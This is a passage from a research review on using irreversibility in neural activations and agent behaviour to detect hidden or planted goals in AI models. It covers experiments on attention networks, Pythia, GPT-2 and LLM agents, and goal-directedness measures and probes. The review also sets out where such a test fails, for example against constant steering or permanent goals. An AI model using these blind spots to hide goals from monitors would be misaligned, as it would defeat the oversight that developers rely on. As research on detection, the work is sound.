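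Matched models, such as a network with a planted goal and its goal-free twin, avoid this problem because they can be run on natural text. The twin should receive the same amount of additional training on neutral material, because ordinary training can change how a network represents time. Han and colleagues found that probes on the InternVideo2 encoder identified the direction of a clip 81.1% of the time after the video-only training stage, but only 49.5% of the time in the version that had also learned to match videos with language. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original version could therefore reveal a large difference unrelated to a goal. Training several twins from different random starting points would show how much ordinary networks vary.

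Any claim of hidden driving requires a model of how the known features behave on their own, and this model can serve as a third control. The researcher could fit it to how those features respond to the text and to one another, then simulate it on the same texts. If the real data are more irreversible than the simulation, the excess could come from a hidden influence or from an ordinary interaction between known features that the model missed.

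*Decomposing the local arrow of time in interacting systems* illustrates the second possibility with a feature z that depends on two randomly flipping inputs. If z copies one of them, pairwise statistics account for all the irreversibility. But if z is on only when exactly one input is on, every pair looks reversible, and the irreversibility appears only when all three features are considered together. A model that included only pairwise relationships would miss this irreversibility, and a researcher might attribute it to hidden driving even though all three features were known.

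The paper's method can separate how much pairs, triplets and larger groups of variables contribute to irreversibility, but it only works when one variable changes at a time. In a transformer, many activations change with every token, so researchers would have to include these group interactions in their statistical model and check its predictions on new text. They could then alter the unread activations directly and see whether the unexplained irreversibility changes.

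## Irreversibility measured in artificial networks, generated text and AI agents

Few researchers have measured irreversibility in AI systems, and mostly in small or old models. Their studies report how large the irreversibility is, how it compares with the method's error, and sometimes where it comes from.

### Small networks that learn to circulate

Kim studied attention models whose state has only two coordinates, which is few enough to estimate currents on a grid. At each time step, an attention layer calculates an average step from the present state, and the simulation adds random noise. Attention compares the state z with a set of stored vectors m and gives each one a score,

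zᵀMm / √d,

where d is the number of coordinates and M, the query-key matrix, combines two of the layer's weight matrices. If M is symmetric, swapping z and m leaves the score unchanged. In ordinary transformers M is usually asymmetric, so asymmetry alone is no cause for suspicion.

Kim first chose M by hand. In a simplified version with linear attention, the state decays towards the centre at rate 1/2 while rotating at an adjustable speed θ. The formula for a rotating linear process, 2w²/a, gives an entropy production of 4θ² nats per unit time. Kim estimated the average step and the density of states from simulated trajectories alone. These estimates gave an entropy production of 4.21 for θ = 1, where the exact value is 4.00, and 15.9 for θ = 2, where it is 16.0.

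For θ = 0 the true value is zero, but the estimate was about 0.2 nats, which Kim attributes largely to dividing the plane into boxes. For the true value to be 0.2 nats, the state would have to turn at 0.22 radians per unit time, a little under half its decay rate. This method can hardly distinguish slower circulation from none, even with two coordinates and a known answer.

A second version used softmax attention, as transformers do, in which the weights on the stored vectors add up to one. Entropy production again rose with the asymmetry of M, but it levelled off near 4.8 because the limited weights limit the circulation. This version is nonlinear, so its entropy production depends on the strength of the added noise.

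Kim then had a model learn M by training it to predict the next step of a rotating process. M started out symmetric but became asymmetric within the first hundred training steps, and the model's entropy production rose with it. Across datasets with different rotation speeds, the trained models' entropy production matched that of their data, because the models had learned the data's irreversibility.

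Kim tested whether the asymmetry of M was responsible by replacing the learned matrix with its symmetric part, (M + Mᵀ)/2. Entropy production fell from 5.0 to 0.3, close to the noise floor. Predictions did not become worse on data that only decayed towards the centre, but they did on circulating data, because the true average path spirals inwards while the altered model predicts a straight path to the centre. In longer predictions, the two point in opposite directions by the time the true path has made half a turn.

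This intervention connects irreversibility to a specific set of weights, which no passive measurement could do. But the design made the connection easy to find, because Kim tied the vectors that the layer outputs to the vectors it compares with the state. With that restriction, one can write down where any local rotation comes from. Let C be the covariance of the stored vectors, weighted by attention, and let S and A be the symmetric and antisymmetric parts of M. The antisymmetric part of the layer's local linear map is

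[(CS − SC) − (CA + AC)] / (2√d).

Making M symmetric removes the second bracket. The first remains unless C and S commute, so softmax attention can still produce a little circulation when M is symmetric. A full transformer lacks the tie, and its feedforward blocks, normalisation and residual connections could all contribute to circulation. Kim leaves open which source dominates in a large model. Symmetry plays a similar role in some recurrent networks. *Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics of Associative Memory Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* derives an entropy production that vanishes when the couplings between stored patterns are symmetric.

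Kim observed the whole state, so there was no hidden driving to infer. The experiment is relevant to the second inference, from driving to a particular computation, because it shows how a researcher could test a suspected source by altering it and measuring irreversibility again. It also supports the rival explanation that a network's irreversibility comes from its data.

### Cycles learned from data without an order

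Networks can also become irreversible when trained on data with no direction in time. The network in *Emergence of Nonequilibrium Latent Cycles in Unsupervised Generative Modeling* alternates between an image of 784 black or white pixels and a pattern of five hidden units, each on or off. One set of weights determines the probability of each pattern given the image, and a separate set determines the probability of each image given the pattern. The researchers trained 30 copies from different random starting weights on 3,000 handwritten 0s, 1s and 2s. They drew the images at random, so there was no sequence to learn.

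At the start of training, the network produces all 32 hidden patterns with equal probability whatever the image, so the sequence of patterns is reversible. After training, all 30 networks had positive entropy production. A positive value means little by itself, because two independent sets of weights satisfy detailed balance only in special cases, and counting transitions between 32 patterns gives a positive estimate even for a reversible chain. At 2 nats per independent loop, this excess would be about 0.009 nats per step in a recording of 100,000 steps.

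The behaviour of the networks is stronger evidence. One of the most irreversible networks cycled regularly from 1 to 2 to 0 and back to 1, much like the three-state ring with a strong clockwise bias. In the most irreversible networks, the hidden patterns stayed correlated for up to about 10,000 steps, as expected of a nearly deterministic cycle. Less irreversible networks switched between short cycles. The researchers also trained a network with 24 hidden units on all ten digits and found that some digits followed others unusually often, but they did not report its entropy production.

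Networks that were more irreversible did not score better on log-likelihood, the quantity that training maximised. But only networks with high entropy production came very close to showing the three digits equally often, as the training data do. This is probably because a network that steps through the digits in strict order has to show each one a third of the time. The result is a correlation across 30 runs on one small dataset, so it does not establish that irreversibility improves a model.

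The researchers also compared their network with a restricted Boltzmann machine, a similar network whose sampling satisfies detailed balance by design. With the same number of hidden units, the Boltzmann machine's best average log-likelihood was about −154, compared with −145 to −148 for the irreversible networks, and it tended to get stuck on one digit. The networks were also trained differently, so reversibility may not explain the whole difference.

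Since the images had no order, the cycles must come from the network's own computation. This is a cleaner case for the second inference than Kim's. It is also a counterexample to the third inference, from computation to a goal, because ordinary training on unordered images produced a strong, regular current.

### Rotation between the layers of a language model

Both of these networks apply the same rule at every time step, whereas each layer of a transformer applies its own. Quemy made the closest measurement on a language model's activations, following average token trajectories through the layers of Pythia-160M and repeating several of the tests on Pythia-410M.

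Quemy reduced each state from 768 numbers to 16 components. These keep 82.7% of the variance pooled across layers, but only 12% of the variance at the input to the first layer. For each of the twelve transitions between successive states, Quemy then fitted the average step in two ways. One fit could be any quadratic function of the state. The other had to follow the slope of a potential, as a marble follows the slope of a bowl, so it could not circulate. The rotational share is

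1 − R²(slope) / R²(quadratic),

where R² is the fraction of the variation in steps that a fit explains on held-out tokens. If the quadratic fit explained 80% and the slope explained 60%, the rotational share would be 25%. The actual shares ranged from 4% to 45%.

Part of this rotation may be an artefact of keeping only 16 components. To check, Quemy built an artificial flow using only the symmetric part of the full-width map, so the flow had no rotation. After the same reduction to 16 components, this flow had a rotational share of 1% to 23%.

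For example, suppose the step in one visible component, x₁, equals a discarded component u, the step in u equals x₁, and a second visible component, x₂, does not move. The full map is symmetric because x₁ and u influence each other equally. But if u is correlated with x₂, an observer who sees only x₁ and x₂ will find that x₂ predicts the step in x₁, while x₁ does not predict the step in x₂. The visible map is then asymmetric, and part of it looks like rotation.

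The control never exceeded 23%, so the reduction can't explain all the rotation at the transition where the real share was 45%, though it might explain all of it at transitions with small shares. The smallest share also depended on the fitting method: it rose from 4% to 19%, at the last transition, when Quemy penalised large coefficients in the potential a hundred times more heavily. Another artificial flow, which kept the whole linear map but dropped the nonlinear part, had shares of 3% to 42%, so most of the measured rotation is already present in the linear map.

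Even real rotation between layers does not imply entropy production. Suppose one layer turns a round cloud of states 30 degrees clockwise and the next turns it 30 degrees anticlockwise. Each also shrinks the cloud slightly and adds enough noise to restore its size. A fit would find strong rotation at both transitions. But trajectories through both layers have the same statistics forwards and backwards, because a reversed trajectory also turns clockwise first and anticlockwise second, so the entropy production is zero. If both layers turned the cloud clockwise, the reversed trajectory would turn anticlockwise twice, and the difference would be detectable.

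Conversely, a stack of layers can be irreversible without any rotation, because the states grow with depth. A rotational share from separate fits therefore doesn't show that entropy is produced or put a bound on the amount. Calculating entropy production requires comparing whole trajectories with their reversals and knowing the strength of the noise. Quemy's noise term is the residual of the fit, and Quemy acknowledges that this residual has not been shown to be diffusion.

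Quemy also tested for equilibrium more directly. In a stationary reversible diffusion with uniform noise, steps point on average towards regions where states are more common. Quemy found that 48% of held-out tokens moved towards denser regions. Randomly pairing each token's step with the density gradient at another token gave 49%, while artificial reversible flows gave 100%. The layers therefore do not behave like an equilibrium process. In a cell this would suggest driving, but a stack of different layers has no reason to be in equilibrium.

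The study also gives an example of how estimators fail as the number of dimensions grows, even with at most 64 of the 768 dimensions. The most flexible method predicted each token's step from its 64 nearest neighbours. It explained more than a linear fit at all twelve transitions with 8 components and at eleven with 16, but at only five with 32 and one with 64. The neighbours had become too distant, with their spread growing from 11% to 28% of the cloud's radius. Using more neighbours made the result worse.

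Averaging over contexts may hide the computation of most interest, because it would remove most of a model's response to a particular situation. At full width, the nonlinear part accounted for about 3% of the step for average trajectories but 17% for individual states. So far, the study has established only rotation in a fitted description of the layers. It has not established visible irreversibility, which is the starting point of the first inference.

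### Running text backwards through GPT-2

Sagawa's score for a text is the log probability that a model assigns to the text minus the log probability that the same model assigns to its reversal. Both calculations start from the same beginning-of-text marker, and together they take only twice as much computation as scoring the text once. The average score over texts sampled from the model is never negative, although individual texts can have negative scores.

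Sagawa's backward process assigns probabilities to a reversed sequence of events using the rules for moving forwards in time, so the score does not measure how well one can infer the past from the future. Sagawa illustrates the difference with a child who doesn't study and a mother who then gets angry. One can reasonably infer from the mother's anger that the child didn't study. But in the reversed sequence, the mother gets angry and then the child doesn't study, which is much less likely.

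The entropy production splits exactly into one non-negative contribution per token. Each contribution is the average divergence between the correct distribution for that token given all the later tokens and the model's prediction when it reads those later tokens in reverse. Language models rarely see reversed text in training, so these predictions may be arbitrary. Two models that behave alike on ordinary text could therefore get different scores merely because they respond differently to reversed text, which would complicate a comparison between a network with a planted goal and its twin.

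In the first experiment, Sagawa sampled 516 texts of 120 tokens from GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters. Reversing the order of the tokens gave scores concentrated well above zero, which Sagawa attributes mostly to broken grammar. Reversing the order of the sentences gave much smaller scores, though their average was still positive.

To make sentence reversal unambiguous, Sagawa cut each text after its last complete sentence and excluded the roughly 3% of texts that had no complete sentence. Token reversal gave almost the same average score on the shortened texts as on the full ones, so the cutting did not cause the smaller scores.

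A positive total can also come from how a sequence starts. Sagawa gives a simple Gaussian example where the first value y₁ is random noise e₁ and the second is y₂ = He₁ + e₂, with both noises having variance 1. When the values are put through the model in reverse order, y₂ takes the place of the first noise and y₁ − Hy₂ takes the place of the second. Their squares add up to 2 + H⁴ on average, instead of 2, so the entropy production is H⁴/2. With H = 0.5 this is 0.03 nats. A stationary process of one Gaussian variable is reversible, so this excess comes from starting at a fixed point instead of in the stationary state.

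As sequences get longer, the total for one variable levels off, while in an irreversible example with two variables it keeps growing in proportion to length. Measuring the score at several lengths would therefore help separate a steady rate from an effect of the start of the sequence. The main GPT-2 experiment used only one length.

### Causal and non-causal texts

Sagawa's second experiment tested whether the score depends on the order of events. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 60 texts of four sentences each. Half were stories with a chain of events, such as a glass slipping, falling and breaking, then someone sweeping up the pieces. The other half were lists of unrelated facts, such as how to play four musical instruments. Sagawa then scored all the texts with GPT-2, a much less capable language model.

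With sentence reversal, causal texts tended to have higher scores per token than non-causal ones (p = 4.5 × 10⁻⁶). Across all 900 pairings of a causal text with a non-causal one, the causal text scored higher in 746, or 83%. With token reversal, it scored higher in 469, or 52%, which is close to chance (p = 0.78), apparently because the broken grammar obscured any effect of the order of events.

Sagawa supplied the glass story in the prompt as an example, and it had one of the highest scores among the causal texts. Removing it would barely change a rank-based comparison, since the causal text would still score higher in at least 716 of the remaining 870 pairs. The pattern also appeared in a second set from Claude Opus 4.6 and in sets written by GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But all the sets came from the same prompt, and nobody checked the two categories against an independent definition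 of causality.

It is also unclear which feature of the stories GPT-2 responds to. Sagawa names real causal dependence, mere order in time and the conventions of storytelling as possible contributions. Pronouns are a simpler possibility. The second sentence of the glass story begins with "It", meaning the glass, so reversing the sentences puts the pronoun before its noun. The sentences about musical instruments don't refer to one another. Repeating the experiment with nouns in place of the pronouns would show how much of the difference comes from the pronouns.

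For the first inference, from visible irreversibility to hidden driving, these results mainly indicate that a text's content could cause false positives. They can't support the second inference, because the score uses only the model's output probabilities.

### Agents that nearly satisfy detailed balance

Song and colleagues examined loops in the behaviour of agents. In the word game with letter sum 100, they took triplets of words and summed the logarithms of the transition probabilities in each direction around the loop. The difference between the two sums is the cycle affinity. In GPT-5 Nano's data, 140 triplets had transitions in both directions on every link, and for these the two sums agreed within measurement error.

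The same game could not test detailed balance in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Once the model settled, it moved only between ATTITUDE and three other words, never directly among those three, so there were no loops to test.

The second agent searches for a formula that fits a set of measurements. At each step, a language model reads the current formula, which is the agent's state, along with a description of the task, and proposes a new formula. Song and colleagues recorded 50,228 transitions among 7,484 formulas. In 620 triplets, every transition had occurred at least twice, and these triplets too were consistent with detailed balance.

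The errors on some of these loops must be large. The standard error of the log ratio of two counts n and m is roughly √(1/n + 1/m), which is 1 if each transition occurred twice. For a loop of three such links, it is about 1.7. One direction around the loop could then be up to about 30 times as likely as the other without the difference being statistically significant. The agent also used several language models, and pooling their data could have cancelled opposite currents.

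Song and colleagues ran a further test that uses pairs of states instead of loops. Under detailed balance, each state f has a potential V(f), and

ln [P(f→g) / P(g→f)] = V(f) − V(g).

They fitted the potentials by penalising uphill transitions, then correlated the two sides of this equation. The correlation was 0.92 for the formula agent and 0.77 for the word game with GPT-5 Nano.

The revised version of the paper adds two controls, a floor and a ceiling, that make these numbers easier to interpret. The floor is the correlation after each transition is assigned a random destination, which shows how much correlation the fitting creates. The ceiling comes from simulated data that have the same sample size and satisfy detailed balance exactly.

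| Agent's task | Pairs of states | Floor | Measured correlation | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas that fit data, several models | 1,317 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Words with letter sum 100, GPT-5 Nano | 329 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words starting with S, Qwen2.5-72B | 240 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Numbers with digit sum 15, Qwen2.5-72B | 15 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Words with letter sum divisible by 10, Qwen2.5-72B | 7 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
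| Random strings, GPT-5 Nano | 455 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Random strings, Qwen2.5 models | 172 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.95 |

The agents with meaningful tasks are closer to their ceilings than to their floors, although the difference is small for the five-letter words, and two of the other tasks have very few pairs. Every agent falls short of its ceiling. A correlation of 0.92 leaves 15% of the variation in the log ratios unexplained, while sampling error alone would leave about 6%. For the word game, the figures are 41% and 19%. Song and colleagues accept that the gap reflects a real departure from detailed balance and describe their result as a tendency.

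The best-sampled states suggest the same thing. For the formula agent, the scatter around the fit was about 0.85 times what sampling error predicts across all pairs, measured by chi-squared per degree of freedom. It rose to about 1.2 for the 615 pairs whose states each had at least 50 recorded transitions. With that many independent pairs, chance would seldom push the ratio above 1.1. Song and colleagues attribute the rise to a slight mismatch between this subset and a potential fitted to all the data, but weak loops would also explain it.

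A high correlation can coexist with strongly driven loops. Suppose differences in potential contribute log ratios with a standard deviation of 3, and driving adds 1 to the log ratio of every link in the clockwise direction. If the two contributions are uncorrelated, the correlation is 3/√10, or about 0.95. A loop of three links then has an affinity of 3, which makes a clockwise turn about 20 times as likely as an anticlockwise one. The loop test would detect this driving with enough data, but the correlation alone would not.

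### Transitions seen in only one direction

Both tests need pairs of states with transitions in both directions, but most connected pairs had transitions in only one. The formula agent had 18,935 one-way pairs and 1,317 two-way pairs, and the word game had 8,805 one-way pairs and 329 two-way pairs. The correlations therefore describe about 7% and 4% of the connected pairs.

This selection tends to remove the most strongly driven loops, which would violate detailed balance the most. Suppose a ring of three states moves clockwise 99% of the time, and a researcher records 30 transitions from each state, about the average in the word game. The chance of seeing at least one anticlockwise jump is 26% for a given state and about 2% for all three, so the loop test would leave out nearly every such ring. A ring that moves clockwise two-thirds of the time would almost always qualify.

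A one-way pair does not by itself violate detailed balance, because even under detailed balance a state with a much lower potential receives many transitions and returns few. Most of the one-way pairs also came from a single observed transition, so the reverse might have appeared with a little more data. The missing pairs therefore neither confirm nor rule out detailed balance.

Song and colleagues tried to use an inequality to test these pairs. If the agent never went from f to g in N(f) attempts, the probability of that transition is likely below 1/N(f). Putting this limit into the detailed-balance equation gives an upper bound on V(f) − V(g), which they compared with the fitted potentials. They report that the pairs basically satisfied the inequality.

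This check can detect strong loops in principle. On a one-way ring with equally sampled states, each transition would require the next state to have a lower potential. The potential can't fall at every step and still return to its starting value, so at least one link must break the inequality. But Song and colleagues judged the result by a line that lies above 90% of the plotted pairs, which allows roughly one pair in ten to break the inequality. A one-way loop of ten states needs to break it only once. To rule out such loops, a researcher would have to search the one-way transitions for closed paths and then collect more data on each path found.

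### An agent that breaks detailed balance

Song and colleagues also built an agent that violates detailed balance. Its state is a string of random integers that a program generates from a starting number, called a seed. GPT-5 Nano reads the string and predicts the next integer, which becomes the seed for the next string. They obtained 14,705 usable transitions from 64,000 runs. The correlation was only 0.37, and the sums around closed loops were not consistent with zero. A second version, which pooled five sizes of Qwen2.5, had a correlation of 0.43.

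These agents show that the tests can detect broken detailed balance with realistic amounts of data, so weak tests alone do not explain the agreement in the word game. However, the selection of two-way transitions still limits what the tests can find.

A plausible reason for the failure is that the seed program scrambles any relation between one string and the next. The probability of moving from string A to string B is then not systematically related to the probability of moving back, and arbitrary probabilities rarely satisfy detailed balance. In the other tasks, the model can evaluate both states as answers to the same question, which could give the two probabilities a common basis.

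Song and colleagues expect detailed balance to lose its meaning for agents that make many tool calls or interact heavily with an outside environment, and many practical agents do both. The agents they tested made a single language-model call per step and used models from 2025 or earlier, so the approximate balance they found may not extend to more elaborate systems.

For the random-string agents, too, the first inference holds but the second probably does not. An observer who saw only their transitions could correctly conclude that something keeps the process out of detailed balance. But it would probably be a mistake to conclude that the cause is uninterpreted computation in the language model, because an ordinary program outside the model does the scrambling.

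## Whether irreversibility indicates a goal

Suppose a researcher has shown that uninterpreted computation, rather than the input, the architecture or any known feature, makes a network's readable features irreversible. The researcher would still have to show that this computation is goal-directed. Inferring a goal from irreversibility is safe only if goal-directed systems tend to be irreversible and other systems tend not to be, and there are clear exceptions to both tendencies.

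### Pursuing an outcome reversibly

The simplest process that seeks a target is noisy descent in a potential. In one dimension, with a target g, it is

dx = −a(x − g) dt + √(2D) dW.

The state returns to g after a disturbance and follows g if g moves. Yet once the state has settled, it is a stationary Gaussian variable, so its entropy production is zero. The marble in a bowl behaves the same way, and a sceptic could fairly object that a marble has no goal.

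The Metropolis algorithm is harder to dismiss. *Role of current fluctuations in nonreversible samplers* (2021) lists it among the standard ways to sample from a distribution in physics, chemistry and statistics. A program could use it to search for good delivery schedules. At each step, the program proposes a random change to the schedule, and it is as likely to propose any change as its reverse. It always accepts a change that raises the schedule's score. If the change lowers the score by Δ, the program accepts it with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T controls how readily it accepts such changes.

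In the long run, the program visits each schedule with a probability proportional to e^(score/T). Take two neighbouring schedules whose scores differ by Δ. The program visits the better one e^(Δ/T) times as often, but accepts the move away from it only e^(−Δ/T) times as often as the move towards it, so the two moves are equally frequent. With a difference of 5T, the program spends 148 times as long in the better schedule and still produces no entropy. If a road closes and the scores change, it finds new schedules. The program's computation is goal-directed by definition, because it selects schedules for their scores and adjusts when circumstances change. The agents that Song and colleagues studied also moved towards preferred states, but they satisfied detailed balance only roughly.

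Transients look irreversible with or without a goal, so irreversibility during the approach to a target can't be evidence of a goal. This applies to both processes before they settle, and to the entire run of a search that stops at the first good answer, since such a search never settles.

Planning doesn't require a current either. In Kim's framework, a plan is the most probable path from the present state to a chosen end state in a given time. If attention is symmetric, only the slope of a potential shapes this path. Asymmetric attention adds a sideways force that bends the path, much as a magnetic field bends the path of a charged particle. Kim derives these results from the equations but leaves measuring planning to later work.

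### What a constant steering vector does

Activation steering is a common way to change a model's behaviour. The researcher picks a direction v that represents a concept and adds a multiple of it to the hidden state H, giving H + αv. The irreversibility test can completely miss this kind of steering.

Add a constant vector u to a linear relaxing process:

dz = (−Az + u) dt + √(2D) dW.

The push u moves the average state from zero to A⁻¹u, but deviations from the new average obey the same equation as before, so the entropy production does not change. In two dimensions it is (A12 − A21)²/(A11 + A22), which does not contain u. With one variable and a = D = 1, a push of u = 3 moves the average by three standard deviations, which is enough to change a model's behaviour greatly. The entropy production is zero before and after the push.

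Reversible nonlinear processes behave in the same way. If the state moves down the slope of a potential U(z), a constant vector u changes the potential to U(z) − u·z, and the motion stays reversible as long as the new potential still confines the state. If a nonlinear process is irreversible, a constant vector can raise or lower its entropy production by moving the state to a region with stronger or weaker currents.

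The same constant push has a different effect around a closed loop. If a particle drifts clockwise round a ring at speed u with noise strength D, its entropy production is

σ = u²/D,

or 9 nats per unit time for u = 3 and D = 1. As with any one-way loop, no potential can account for this push.

An ordinary steering vector would not drive such a loop, though, even if the activations lay on a ring. Its direction is fixed, so it pushes the state clockwise on one side of the ring and anticlockwise on the other, and the two effects cancel over a full turn. The state gathers on one side instead of circulating. To keep the state circulating, the push would have to change direction as the state moves round.

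### Irreversibility without a goal

A process can be irreversible without having a goal. Examples are a clock, whose hands always turn the same way, and the network that learned to cycle through handwritten digits.

Samplers are a more instructive case because they can be made irreversible without changing their target distribution. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) explains that a reversible sampler tends to return to states it has just left, and that breaking detailed balance can reduce this and speed up exploration. In *Irreversible Langevin samplers and variance reduction*, Rey-Bellet and Spiliopoulos (2014) add a circulating drift to noisy descent in a potential, which leaves the long-run distribution unchanged. They prove that averages of typical observables then converge faster.

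The rotating linear process shows the size of the effect. Without rotation, the state decays towards the centre at rate a. Adding rotation at angular speed w leaves the long-run distribution exactly as it was, but multiplies the variance of a long-run average of x by

a² / (a² + w²).

With a = 1 and w = 3, the rotating sampler needs a tenth of the running time to reach the same accuracy. It produces entropy at a rate of 2w²/a, or 18 nats per unit time, compared with zero for the original. The average squared distance from the centre converges no faster, because rotation does not change the distance. Rey-Bellet and Spiliopoulos characterise such exceptions in general.

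The two samplers favour the same states to the same degree, so any outcome someone attributes to one fits the other equally well. The 18 nats come entirely from how the sampler moves between those states. Training could favour irreversible computation simply because it is efficient, and Kim suggests that irreversibility may be a resource for prediction.

### Why unexplained irreversibility could still be a useful lead

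There is still a reasonable argument for the proposal. A goal that guides behaviour normally affects the behaviour more than the behaviour affects the goal, and one-way influence breaks detailed balance. In the hidden-target example, this influence produced 0.5 nats of irreversibility per unit time.

Control that relies on memory and feedback often produces irreversibility too. For example, a thermostat might turn a heater on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C. At 20 °C the heater may be on or off, depending on which threshold the room crossed last. The system goes from cold with the heater on, to warm with it on, to warm with it off, to cold with it off, and never in the opposite order. If hidden goals in neural networks often worked like this, researchers might be able to use unexplained irreversibility to decide where to look, though they could not tell from irreversibility alone what they had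 found.

For that to help, several things would have to be true. The target would have to change during the recording. In the hidden-target example, let r be the noise strength of the target divided by that of the visible variable. The entropy production is then

σ = r a² / (a + b).

For a = b = 1, entropy production falls from 0.5 nats at r = 1 to 0.005 at r = 0.01. As r approaches 0, the target becomes a constant steering vector and produces no entropy. A permanent goal would therefore be harder to detect than a shifting one. The test would have to pick up changes in the plans or sub-goals that serve the permanent goal, and those changes would have to affect at least two readable features in different ways or at different speeds.

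Hidden goals would also have to produce more unexplained irreversibility than the rest of a network's uninterpreted computation, such as tracking grammar or position. Nobody has measured whether they do.

Finally, researchers would need to trace the irreversibility to particular directions in activation space. A rough ranking might be enough. Suppose one of 10,000 candidate directions carries a hidden goal, and researchers can test each direction by altering it. Testing in random order, they would find the right one after about 5,000 tests on average. If an irreversibility score reliably placed it in the top 1%, they would need at most 100 tests. Up to 99 of those directions would be false leads, but each would take only one test to rule out. Low base rates are a much bigger problem when irreversibility is used to detect whether a network has a hidden goal at all.

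### What a claim about goals requires

In a house where nothing changes, a timer could switch the heater at the same moments as a thermostat and produce the same record, with the same irreversibility. Opening a window distinguishes the two, because the thermostat then keeps the heater on for longer, while the timer follows its schedule and the room gets cold.

To show that the thermostat pursues a goal, we have to identify an outcome (a room at about 20 °C), show that the system adjusts to reach it when circumstances change, and show that the part said to contain the goal affects behaviour. Turning the dial to 25 °C would be enough to show the last of these. An irreversibility score doesn't identify an outcome, and it can't establish the other two because it comes from passive observation.

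MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the first two requirements into a number. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, asks how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it is trying to achieve a stated outcome. For a single decision, the assumption takes the form of a model that chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). The utility says how good each result is, and β says how strongly the system prefers good results. The measure is

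maximum over β of the average of [ln(model's probability of the chosen action) − ln(1/number of actions)].

In one example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model gives this choice a probability of 80%, so the average log probability it assigns to the mouse's choices is −0.50. The average for a coin flip is −0.69, and the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69 nats, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

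This quantity has no fixed relation to entropy production. If the cheese moves at random between trials and the mouse chooses independently each time, the sequence of trials has the same statistics forwards and backwards, so its entropy production is zero whether the mouse scores 0.19 or 0.69. If the mouse instead has three exits, with cheese behind a random one, and visits A, B and C in strict rotation whatever it smells, its goal-directedness towards the cheese is zero but the entropy production of its choices is infinite.

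MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero on their measure of goal-directedness for any outcome it can't affect. They note that the measure can't be computed from observational data alone, since it requires running different policies in the environment. The score also depends heavily on which outcome the researcher names, and naming the wrong one may make it misleadingly low. Any deterministic system is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions if the utility function is flexible enough, so they see little value in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. They hope to apply the measure to utilities defined on a network's hidden states, which would bring it closer to the search for hidden goals.

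Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece, any cheese or just an end to its hunger, and its behaviour in the maze fits all three. Looking inside the mouse may not settle the matter, because it might be searching only for something yellow, and whether yellow things are cheese depends on the maze. They conclude that a goal-directedness score measures how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

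They also trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two classification tasks and tried to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that networks do not encode goals directly, but the experiment supports a narrower conclusion because the classifiers were given only raw weights, and many different sets of weights can perform the same task. The experiment did not test whether the networks' activations on particular inputs would have revealed the task.

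Rajcic and Søgaard's argument about description is stronger, and it also applies to irreversibility. Once a researcher fixes the features, time step and bins, entropy production is a definite number, but the same activations could serve different outcomes in different environments. They accept that goal measures can still be useful tools if researchers state their assumptions. That may be enough for safety work, because a developer mainly needs to know what a model will do in new circumstances.

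Showing a causal effect takes an intervention. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives an example in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced an internal feature for Texas with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Even a successful intervention can leave the interpretation open. Šekrst and Geld point out that if altering a state changes a model's choice, the state might be a belief, a representation of the instructions or just a disposition towards some output.

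### Reading goals and plans from activations

Researchers can also look for goals directly. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid mazes to a marked square. They trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations. A small neural network identified about 70–75% of the cells correctly, compared with 39% for a linear probe. Another probe predicted the model's next move correctly 66.5% of the time from activations taken just after its written reasoning, whereas guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

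The model's moves were optimal for the reconstructed maze 82.5% of the time. This alone is weak evidence that the model follows an internal map, because its moves were optimal for the real maze even more often, about 87% of the time. Its mistakes are more informative, because an average of 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one, as one would expect if the model was heading for the goal using an imprecise map. However, altering a single layer's activations at the positions the probes had read did not change the model's behaviour. Only changes to all layers at once had an effect, so the causal requirement remains largely unmet.

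An irreversibility score would add little to this experiment, because the researchers already knew the goal. Each successful run also ends at the goal, so the record is a transient with no stationary state. The score could even mislead, because it would rate an agent walking in circles as more irreversible than one stuck moving back and forth between two squares, although both have failed.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, provide much stronger causal evidence. They define a goal as an internal state that forms before the action, can lead to different actions in different settings, and persists while the model acts. They gave a 32-billion-parameter coding model lists of two to four small tasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They searched its attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one,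 and found 122 that carried information about the next task.

A readout from the output of these heads correctly described the next task more than 90% of the time, three tokens before the model began to write the code for it. When Sen Sharma and colleagues copied the output into a prompt in another programming language, the model carried out the copied task in about 87% of cases, using different code. When they copied the output from just before the code began, this worked in up to 96% of cases.

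The model seems to repeatedly reread the task list in the prompt and compare it with the code written so far, rather than carry the goal forward from token to token. To test this, the researchers replaced the information that a broader set of 250 heads retrieved from the task list with information from a different list. The model switched to the other list's task about 94% of the time. Replacing the signal the heads used to search the list, which should reflect the model's progress, had the predicted effect about 57% of the time, compared with 3% for random heads.

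These results are discouraging for an irreversibility test. The task list influences the activations, but the activations can't change the list. This is the one-way influence that the proposal relies on, yet the list stays the same, so it acts like a constant steering vector. The model's progress does change, but progress through a list is irreversible in any model that follows instructions. If a model recomputed a goal from its weights in the same way, that goal would be constant too, though nobody has shown that trained-in goals work like this.

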